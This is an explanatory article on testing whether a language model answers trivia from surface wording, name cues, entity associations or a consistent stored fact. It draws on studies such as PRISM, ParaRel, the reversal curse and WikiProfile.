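# Testing whether a language model answers trivia from the wording of the question or from a consistent internal model of the facts

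## What a correct answer can and cannot show

People often ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trivia questions to find out what it has learned. Asked "Where is Paris located?", almost any current model will correctly answer "France". The model may hold this fact in a form it can also use for other purposes, such as working out which currency a visitor to Paris needs. Or its answer may depend on the question's surface form, which is its words, word order and grammar, apart from what it means. The correct answer alone doesn't show which of these is true.

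### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes by predicting one word or piece of a word (a token) at a time. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of an unfinished sentence supplied as the prompt: "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one of the likeliest, and the process repeats with the longer text. Here the likeliest continuation is a fact, so completing the sentence also answers a question. The pick is partly random, and the same question may bring different answers on different occasions, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. A single answer is therefore one sample from the replies the model could give.

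The probabilities come from training. For the line "Mary had a little lamb", the model receives "Mary" and predicts the next word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) to make "had" more likely. It then does the same with "Mary had". Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, the training data, and afterwards train the model further to follow instructions. Nobody has to enter the fact that Paris is in France. Whatever produces that answer developed as a by-product of better prediction, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

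Testers usually cannot check whether the exact question and its answer appear in the training data, though it would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that public information about training data is limited and inconsistent, and that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies yearly, gave 13 of them an average of 41 points out of 100 and found that training data "continues to be opaque". Publishing a model's weights does not solve this problem, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so and scored 32 and 26.

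*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that matches the output of the open OLMo models against all of their training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A match shows that the words occurred in the data, which was already clear for Paris and France, but it does not show that the answer came from those words.

### Five explanations of "France"

The simplest explanation for a correct answer is that the model memorised the wording. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence from training, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. A model's weights can be enough to rebuild a text, even though they are only numbers and OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of what they train on. *Extracting books from production language models*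 (2026) reports extracting two whole novels nearly word for word from a commercial model. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that models can also reproduce passages of *The Great Gatsby*, and that larger models do so more. A common quiz question with a one-word answer is far easier to memorise than a novel.

A model could also answer from the question's grammar. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb, and a recurring sequence of parts of speech like this is called a syntactic template. If questions with this template nearly always belong to one domain in the training data, such as countries, the model may learn a template-domain association, a link between the two that can influence its answer regardless of what the prompt means. It would then answer with a country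 because of the template, and choose France because of the word "Paris". Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, after a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template. They also describe a similar link between particular words and a domain, which should fail when random words replace the original ones.

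A model can also answer correctly by guessing from a cue. A model that has stored nothing about Astrid Lindgren can still complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and also describes a cue in the phrasing. "Was born in" appears with London so often that a model may answer "London" for an unknown "Adam Doe". Such guesses are probably common among correct answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as cases of recall. They judged that 510 of these completions likely relied on such cues.

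An entity association is only a link between two names, so "Paris" brings up "France" whatever the question. If a tester asks only where Paris is, the association will look like knowledge because it produces the correct answer.

The remaining explanation is an internal model of the fact, meaning stored information that the language model can use consistently when the question is reworded, asked in the reverse direction, or asked about the fact's consequences. ("Internal model" here never means the language model itself.) This is a stricter standard than answering correctly when the wording changes. Nwadike and colleagues use the word "comprehension" for associations that hold up under paraphrase, and an entity association would pass that test easily.

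### What each explanation predicts

All five explanations predict "France" for the original question, so asking it again cannot distinguish between them. A long run of correct answers to questions with the same structure about Rome, Cairo and four hundred other cities would support most of the five about equally. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that plausible output does not reveal which process produced it. They propose constructing tasks on which relying on surface statistics would produce a different output from relying on meaning.

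For trivia, the test is a set of matched prompts, each of which changes some features of the original question and keeps others fixed. A simple fact links a subject (Paris) to an object (France). A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject. A disfluent prompt keeps the template but fills it with random words of the same parts of speech, which removes the meaning. The tester can also replace the subject with an invented name, or keep the subject and ask something else about it. The table extends a scheme that Shaib and colleagues drew up for their own prompts.

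| Explanation | Reworded: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | Reversed: "Which city is in France?" | Nonsense in the same template, with "Paris" kept | Invented name: "Where is Brellstadt located?" | Different question: "What food do they eat in Paris?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | Fails, unless the change is very small | Fails | Fails | No steady answer | No help |
| Template-domain association | "France" if the template survives; otherwise unreliable | No help, as the template is new | "France" | Some country | "France" if the question is recast in the old template; otherwise no help |
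| Guess from a cue | "France" | Some French-sounding city | Perhaps "France", as the name is still there | "Germany", from the sound of the name | Something stereotypically French |
| Entity association | "France" | "Paris", if the link runs both ways | "France" | No steady answer | "France" |
| Internal model of the fact | "France" | "Paris" | Not "France"; ideally an objection | Ideally "I don't know" | A food, or at least not "France" |

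No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. Answering "France" to the nonsense prompt is equally consistent with a template-domain association and an entity association. The food question separates these two because it keeps the name but drops the template, so if the model answers "France" there too, it is responding to the name. Rewording doesn't distinguish an internal model from a cue-based guess, because the name that provides the cue stays the same. The "Brellstadt" question does, because there is no fact to store about Brellstadt and a confident "Germany" can only be a guess.

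The reversed question about Paris is a poor test because "Lyon" would be just as correct. Reversed questions are also subject to the reversal curse, which Nwadike and colleagues describe as a model answering correctly in one direction and failing in the other. A failure on the reverse question therefore shows that the information is less usable than it might be, but it may still be stored. Saynova and colleagues observe that most openly available models have no built-in way to abstain. Such a model will name some country for the invented Brellstadt whatever is happening inside it, so the useful check is whether it names the same country when the tester rephrases the question.

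A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the question is varied. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, varying the phrasing, format, context and language of each question while keeping its answer the same. One model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico, but put it in Pakistan when the context changed. The researchers also measured how far a model's internal state drifted as the question varied. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, those with steadier internal states stayed correct 83.8% of the time under a new kind of variation, compared with 66.3% for the less steady ones. This comparison is a correlation and does not show which of the five explanations accounts for any one answer.

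Surface form does not explain everything. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models in plain English, without example sentences, and asked for text that followed the rules. The correct output went against familiar patterns of wording. The models' success varied a good deal, but for each rule, at least one model clearly followed it. This is evidence that some models can act on meaning when surface statistics favor a different output, though it concerns instructions in the prompt and not facts from training.

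### Mixed cases

The rows of the table are pure types, and an actual model may not match any of them. Models can fall anywhere on a range from lookup, which returns a stored string, to abstraction, where the information no longer depends on any particular string. Zimmerman and colleagues see no sharp boundary between the two, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that write code. A model can also shift along the range during training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts and could then generalise from them. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite shift, in which individual memorised examples come to dominate late in training.

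Memorisation and generalisation may even share components. On a reasoning task with some noise in the training data, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the components a model used to generalise seemed to be a subset of those it used to memorise. Most of this work studies tasks quite different from geography questions, so it is a reason to avoid either-or verdicts more than a measurement of how models handle trivia.

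Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) traces how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components respond to the subject and raise the probability of words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others respond to the request for a country and raise the probability of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries, largely regardless of the subject. Their combined effect makes "Italy" the most likely answer, although most of these components could not produce it alone. The subject components have similar effects whatever the question is. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the probability of "basketball". This is an entity association in a model that mostly answers correctly. Whether such combined effects count as an internal model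 depends on whether they produce consistent answers across the whole set of prompts, so the definition above is based on use and does not specify a mechanism.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studies two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A model processes text in successive layers, and for most of the facts examined, at least one alternative set of layers could replace the set that the model normally uses. A prompt that blocks one set may therefore leave another that gives the same answer.

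A tester can start by choosing facts that a model could not easily guess, then write varied questions, including nonsense prompts and absurd questions like those that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, answered in 2020 as if they were ordinary. Before counting a reply to an odd prompt as a failure, the tester has to check whether a sensible reader could have taken the prompt for a real question. Testers who cannot see a model's training data can use planted facts, which they invent and train into the model themselves, so that they know what training data it has had on the subject. If two explanations still fit the answers, inspecting the model's internal activity may provide evidence for one of them. The tester scores the answers last, once there are enough facts, and enough variants of each, to compare whole patterns of answers with the rows of the table.

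## Choosing the facts and ruling out good guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. Before rewording or reversing such a question, a tester should therefore measure how often the model guesses correctly when it has not learned the fact.

### Names and prompts that give the answer away

The usual filters for guessable questions come from tests of BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT was probably relying on the names both times, yet it would get half the points on a quiz with these two questions.

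The researchers took LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts that others had used to measure BERT's knowledge, and deleted questions in which a name hinted at the answer. They first deleted those whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of the questions and lowered the smaller BERT model's average accuracy from 29.2% to 22.3%. For people's names, they then gave BERT prompts about each part of the name, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language", and deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three completions. Accuracy fell further, to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a code for each person or thing instead of its name scored 29.1% before the deletions and 28.2% after them. This suggests that BERT's accuracy fell mostly because it lost the hints in the names, not because the deleted questions were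 easier in general.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied how the words around the subject affect a model's answers. They compared a larger BERT model's answers when the prompt named the subject with its answers when the subject was hidden, as in "[blank] was born in [blank]". They tested 41 relations (a relation is the kind of link a fact states, such as place of birth). In more than half of them, the correlation between the two sets of answers was above 0.6.

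They also built a test set in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. The five most common correct answers cover 48% of the questions in LAMA, on average, and under 8% in the new set. The five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its predictions, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Even a prompt about the wrong fact can score well. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, "was born in" got 40% right and "used to work in" got 11%, apparently because the birth prompt happened to produce cities that were common answers.

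### The PRISM recipe

Saynova and colleagues combined these filters with other checks in PRISM, a procedure first posted in 2024 that applies three diagnostic questions to each completion.

1. Is the model completing a fact at all? "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by "the" doesn't count, while any country does.
2. Is the model confident? Each relation has at least five phrasings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A completion counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five of them. If it appears for only one phrasing, it counts as guesswork. The researchers chose these thresholds by looking through examples.
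3. Could a cue have produced the completion? The word-overlap filter checks whether the completion matches part of the subject's name. The name filter asks the model where the name is common, and the prompt filter replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It". Either of these two flags the completion if it appears among the model's top ten answers.

Name cues survive rewording, so PRISM adds two checks on whether the model could have memorised the fact. For real subjects, it uses Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a proxy for familiarity, with a cut-off of 1,000. It also uses invented subjects whose names sound German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese, or come from fantasy games. The researchers confirmed that Wikidata, a public database of facts, had no entry under these names.

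Together, these checks give four scenarios:

| Scenario | How PRISM selects examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The text doesn't continue with a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject; the answer appears for one phrasing only | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (he was from Philadelphia) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subject; confident answer with one kind of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
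| Exact fact recall | Familiar subject; confident, correct answer with no cue detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The last example is debatable, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore. Poerner and colleagues tested first names and surnames separately, which might have caught it. Saynova and colleagues say their filters let some guesses through. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident completions about invented subjects that no filter caught, including "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer". More than half of these were about capital cities, where the name filter doesn't apply.

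Even perfect filters would leave entity associations in the "exact fact recall" group, because PRISM doesn't include different questions about the same person.

### Auditing CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues studied 1,209 completions from CounterFact, a set of facts that earlier researchers had used to study where GPT-2 XL stores its knowledge. They found 510 in which the model had likely used a heuristic, of which 335 had a prompt cue, 155 a name cue and 20 both. About 365 of the 1,209 concerned subjects with page-view scores below 1,000, so the model is unlikely to have memorised those facts. A filter had also flagged 172 of these. About 478 completions, or 40%, remained as likely recall.

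That figure could be too high or too low. CounterFact has only one phrasing per fact, so the researchers could not check for guesswork among the 478. On the other hand, a cue shows only that the model could have guessed. The model may well associate Lindgren's name with Sweden and also have memorised her birthplace.

Some prompts were poor tests for other reasons. Eight contained the word "not", such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", which had "medicine" marked as correct. For 22 prompts, scrambling the subject made the model more likely to give its original answer, and 18 of these had a prompt cue.

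The mixture matters because researchers had drawn conclusions from it using causal tracing. This method runs a prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the subject, which usually makes the original answer less likely. It then restores the model's original internal activity at one token and one layer at a time. If the answer becomes likely again, that location was important for producing it. Researchers had found that the middle layers were decisive at the last token of the subject, and interpreted this as the place where the model recalls the fact.

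Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing for each scenario and found this pattern clearly only in exact fact recall. In generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Heuristics recall had no decisive location, although the subject's last token mattered more than in generic text. When they mixed exact fact recall, heuristics recall and guesswork in nearly equal parts, the average still showed the exact fact recall pattern, even though two thirds of the examples did not support it. They got similar results with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

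A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the correct scenario 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The scenarios therefore seem to differ inside the model as well as in how the researchers selected them. But the tracing patterns also depended on how probable the completion was, so the model's confidence may explain part of the difference.

### Do newer models guess too?

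GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 (2023) are far weaker than current models, but later studies have used similar filters on newer ones. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that combine two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If a model still answered correctly when "the person" replaced her name, they dropped the question for that model. They also removed subjects whose names reveal too much, such as the University of Washington, and pairs of subject and answer that occurred together in any of 4.8 billion documents. With all these precautions, the models succeeded about a third as often as on a similar set of questions without them. Guessing and other shortcuts clearly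 still mattered, though the study doesn't show how much each precaution contributed.

Names remain strong cues. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, asked GPT-4.1-mini to match people's names to one of 99 nationalities, and it was right 76% of the time. These were real people, so the model may have recognised some of them, but a simple program that had learned only letter patterns reached 48%. The effect may be weaker in longer prompts. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no systematic evidence that real names biased the answers when the prompt referred to the subject of the fact indirectly, through context. A short trivia question contains much less context, so the name probably has more influence on the answer.

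### Page views as a proxy for exposure

Testers can rarely count how often the training data mentions a subject, so they use page views as a proxy. The idea comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which found that models answer more accurately about popular subjects. The link between popularity and accuracy was weaker for questions about, for example, a subject's country or sport, where the models may have relied on surface clues.

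Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked the proxy against the public training data of the OLMo models. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in its 7.4 trillion tokens. The rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.755, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they had selected the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned names of each type from a larger sample, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation was 0.101 among the rarely mentioned names alone and 0.408 among the often mentioned ones. Page views can therefore separate famous writers from obscure ones, but they are almost no help in telling which of two obscure writers a model has seen more often.

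Other comparisons vary just as widely. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to the name itself. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.351 between page views and how often a name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia articles.

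Training text can also mention a subject often but rarely state a particular fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a town that often appears in texts about weather, sports and transport, while its founding year is mentioned in just one section of its Wikipedia page. The paper's results suggest that a model needs enough mentions of each fact to learn it.

A subject's popularity also doesn't show whether a model is recalling a fact or relying on entity association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular subjects were wrong answers based on associations with the subject, compared with 1% for the least popular. High page views make it more plausible that the model has stored the fact, but also that it has only linked the names of the subject and the answer.

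### Picking facts that are hard to guess

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sorts 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether only one answer is acceptable. A relation is easy to guess if it has few possible answers and many subjects share them. Capitals, occupations, musical genres and countries fall into this group, so "Where is Paris located?" is a weak test on its own. Birthplaces are harder to guess, but a city, a region and a country may all be correct.

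Only five relations passed both tests: manufacturer, record label, author, spouse and child. Even these need a check for word overlap between question and answer. Poerner and colleagues' filter removed 81% of LAMA's manufacturer questions, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. Gekhman and colleagues also removed questions that contained their own answer.

Yes-or-no questions are best avoided because a model can get them right by chance. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had six frontier models guess the answers to questions about documents they could not see. Random guessing would yield correct answers to about 3% of the test, all of them on yes-or-no questions and questions that offered two options.

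A tester who still wants to use an easy relation such as country of birth can choose subjects whose answer isn't the most common one and doesn't match their name. Roald Dahl has a Norwegian name but was born in Wales. A model that guesses from the name will answer "Norway", so a correct answer about Dahl is much better evidence than "Sweden" is for Lindgren. The tester should decide beforehand whether to accept "the United Kingdom" too. For Lindgren, the tester would do better to ask for her birthplace, the small town of Vimmerby, which can't be guessed from her name.

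### Measuring the guess rate

Two control prompts show what a model answers when it can't use the fact. One leaves out the subject's name, as in "The writer was born in", and reveals the model's default answer. The other uses an invented name of the same kind, as in "Elsa Lindvarn was born in", and measures the combined effect of the name and the prompt. Using several invented names for each real one helps, because a single name may have an unusual association.

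Newer models complicate this control by declining to answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included questions with no findable answer, many of them about invented people, works and institutions. Qwen3-8B declined all of these, but also 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, and Llama-3-8B declined 11%. A model that declines to answer about Lindvarn may still be relying on the name when it answers about Lindgren, so the tester should require it to name a country in both cases.

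The invented questions must also look like the real ones. In Know2Guess, a simple classifier using only the letters and words of an answerable and an unanswerable question would tell which was which about 98% of the time. A language model could detect the same differences, so it is safest to change only the name.

In a made-up example, a tester asks a model for the birth countries of 200 writers, and it gets 156 right, or 78%. When the prompt leaves out the writer's name, the model outputs "United States", which is correct for 24 of the writers, or 12%. The tester then invents five similar-sounding names for each writer, and the model gives the real writer's country for 600 of these 1,000 names. The guess rate is therefore 60%, and the model's accuracy on the real writers is 18 percentage points higher.

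The share of writers whose birth country the model has stored may be larger than 18%, because it could have guessed some of those countries as well. If it always answers correctly when it has stored the fact, and otherwise guesses with 60% success, then:

stored share = (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate) = (0.78 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.45

This would mean the model has stored 90 of the facts and guessed correctly for 66 of the other 110 writers. But the estimate depends heavily on the guess rate. If the writers the model doesn't know have more revealing names, and it guesses 70% of them correctly, the stored share falls to 27%.

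Writers like Dahl give a more robust estimate. Suppose that for 40 of the 200, the invented names lead to the correct country only 5% of the time, and the model gets 17 of these 40 right. The same formula gives a stored share of 39%, and raising the guess rate to 10% lowers it only to 36%. However, the sample is smaller, and with 40 writers the margin of error on the model's accuracy is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

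## Rewording the question and asking it backwards

Once a tester has chosen facts that are hard to guess, the next step is to change the questions. Three changes alter a question's surface form but should leave a model's knowledge of the fact intact: a paraphrase, a reverse question and an indirect reference, which describes the subject instead of naming it. For Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, they could look like this:

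| Version | Question | Answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" | Vimmerby | |
| Paraphrase | "What is Astrid Lindgren's birthplace?" | Vimmerby | Nothing, if the meaning is the same |
| Indirect reference | "Where was the creator of Pippi Longstocking born?" | Vimmerby | The model must also know who created Pippi |
| Reverse | "Which children's author was born in Vimmerby in 1907?" | Astrid Lindgren | The order of the two names and the kind of answer |

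The last column matters when a model fails. The paraphrase changes only the wording, but the indirect and reversed questions change more than that, so a model can get them wrong for reasons unrelated to wording. The indirect reference does have an advantage over the paraphrase, because it removes the cue in Lindgren's name.

### ParaRel and the choice of wording

Systematic testing with paraphrases goes back to ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. The researchers started with the LAMA prompts, added wordings from an existing collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote others themselves. For example, the patterns for the network that first showed a TV series include "Homeland originally aired on [blank]" and "Homeland premiered on [blank]".

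The consistency score is the percentage of pattern pairs for which the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A relation with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine patterns give 36. A stricter score counts a fact only if the model gets it right with every pattern.

With the original LAMA patterns, the larger BERT model got 48.1% of the facts right. It got 29.5% right with every pattern and 65.7% right with at least one. The share of facts BERT "knows" is therefore anywhere from 30% to 66%, depending on how many wordings must produce the right answer. These figures are generous because the researchers only let the model choose among words that are correct answers for some subject of the same relation.

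A model can guess consistently, so consistency alone doesn't show that it knows the facts. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent, and it was right 23.1% of the time. BERT was also fairly consistent on facts that it never got right, giving the same answer to 48.1% of the pairs of paraphrases, compared with 65.2% for facts that it got right at least once. A tester should therefore run the same paraphrases with invented names too.

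Small modern models show a similar spread. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on up to eight paraphrases of each question in SimpleQuestions, a large set of short factual questions. When Qwen3-8B wrote the paraphrases itself, it answered 24.5% of them correctly. It got 40.8% of the original questions right in at least one wording, but only 10.8% in every wording.

The researchers in that study mainly wanted to find paraphrases that cause errors in other models, and they trained a small model to write them without changing the questions' meaning. GPT-5 had answered 5,437 SimpleQuestions items correctly in their original form. It got 9.9% of these wrong after one such paraphrase, and 26.0% wrong in at least one of five. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

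Ordinary rewording probably lowers accuracy less than this, because the instructions for writing these paraphrases suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The test also used only questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. If GPT-5 got a question right by luck and then missed the paraphrase, that counted as a failure, but questions it first got wrong and would have got right when reworded were left out. A fairer comparison would keep every question and count changes in both directions.

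### The reversal curse

Paraphrases usually leave the subject in the question and the object in the answer. Language models have much more trouble when the two change places. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learned "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that mentions B and asks for A.

The researchers tested this with invented celebrities, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Some training sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as one that mentioned the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" before giving the name Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. After training GPT-3 on these sentences, the researchers asked it about the facts in new words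 and in both directions.

| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more informative, because when the researchers gave GPT-3 a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data. Changing the size or family of the model didn't help, nor did adding other facts in both orders or using far more training sentences. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference, but training on a fact in one order doesn't make it available in the other.

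Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 was right at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

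This result is weaker evidence than the one with invented celebrities, and the researchers call it tentative. GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty. The list also contains only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the easier direction. A parent can also have several children, so the expected celebrity may not be the only correct answer.

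### Order or meaning?

A reverse question usually changes two things. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" reverses the order of the names and replaces "mother" with the inverse relation, "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families.

For some families, the training text included "A is the father of B" but never said that B is the son of A. Under the best training conditions, the models still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time. They had evidently learned from other families how "father" and "son" are related. This question mentions A and asks for B, the same order as in the training text. Accuracy was far lower when a question mentioned B and asked for A. The gap was just as large for relations such as "friend",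 which have no separate inverse to learn. For people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

The models were small and the sentences artificial, but the result suggests that it is useful to also ask "Whose son is Tom Cruise?", which uses the inverse relation but still starts from Cruise. If a model can answer this but can't name Pfeiffer's son, the difficulty is with the order of the names, not the meaning of "son".

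The same experiment limits what we can conclude from a correct reverse answer. Training data includes many sentences that mention France and Paris in both orders. A model could learn each order separately and pass the test without connecting them. Determining whether it stores one fact or two requires inspecting its internal activity.

The curse also depends on how developers prepare the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which don't state whom Alice married.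 A model with a billion weights then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none before. Two models that had seen the same facts could therefore differ on reverse questions because their training data was prepared differently.

### WikiProfile: stored facts that a question doesn't bring out

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but the question failed to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell these apart. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions for each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions are of three kinds:

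- Two encoding prompts include the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear. One breaks off after "along with bassist" for the model to continue, and the other ends with a question about the bassist.
- Four knowledge questions come without the passage. Two ask for Paterson and two ask for the band, each time once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in more casual language.
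- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the knowledge questions with four possible answers.

The researchers tested 13 OpenAI and Google models with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. They collected eight responses to each question, or about 4.5 million in total, and had another model grade them. For each question q, the grade is:

g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

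Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. The definitions then follow from the grades:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

So encoding requires only that some helpful context works, while knowing requires success in every wording and both directions. The researchers always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. Each fact falls into one of five groups:

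| Model | Not encoded, not known | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Not encoded, but known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma3-27b | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma3-1b | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

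Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of them, according to the paper's results section (the introduction gives 25–33%, which fits the table less well). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but it helped with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, although the model may sometimes derive an answer from related facts.

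Many apparent gaps in knowledge are therefore failures of recall. If GPT-5 can't say which band Paterson formed, an ordinary quiz counts the fact as unknown. WikiProfile would often show that GPT-5 can supply the missing name when it sees the original passage. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded almost nine in ten of the facts that it didn't know even with thinking. For Gemma3-1b, the share was about one in eight, so a wrong answer from a small model is still likely to mean that the fact is missing.

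For a strong model, low page views mainly indicate that it may fail to recall a fact when asked a plain question, even if it has encoded that fact. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most viewed pages but only 63.3% from the least viewed.

Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74.0% when it reversed that order. Thinking reduced this gap from about nine percentage points to two. With multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in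 both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

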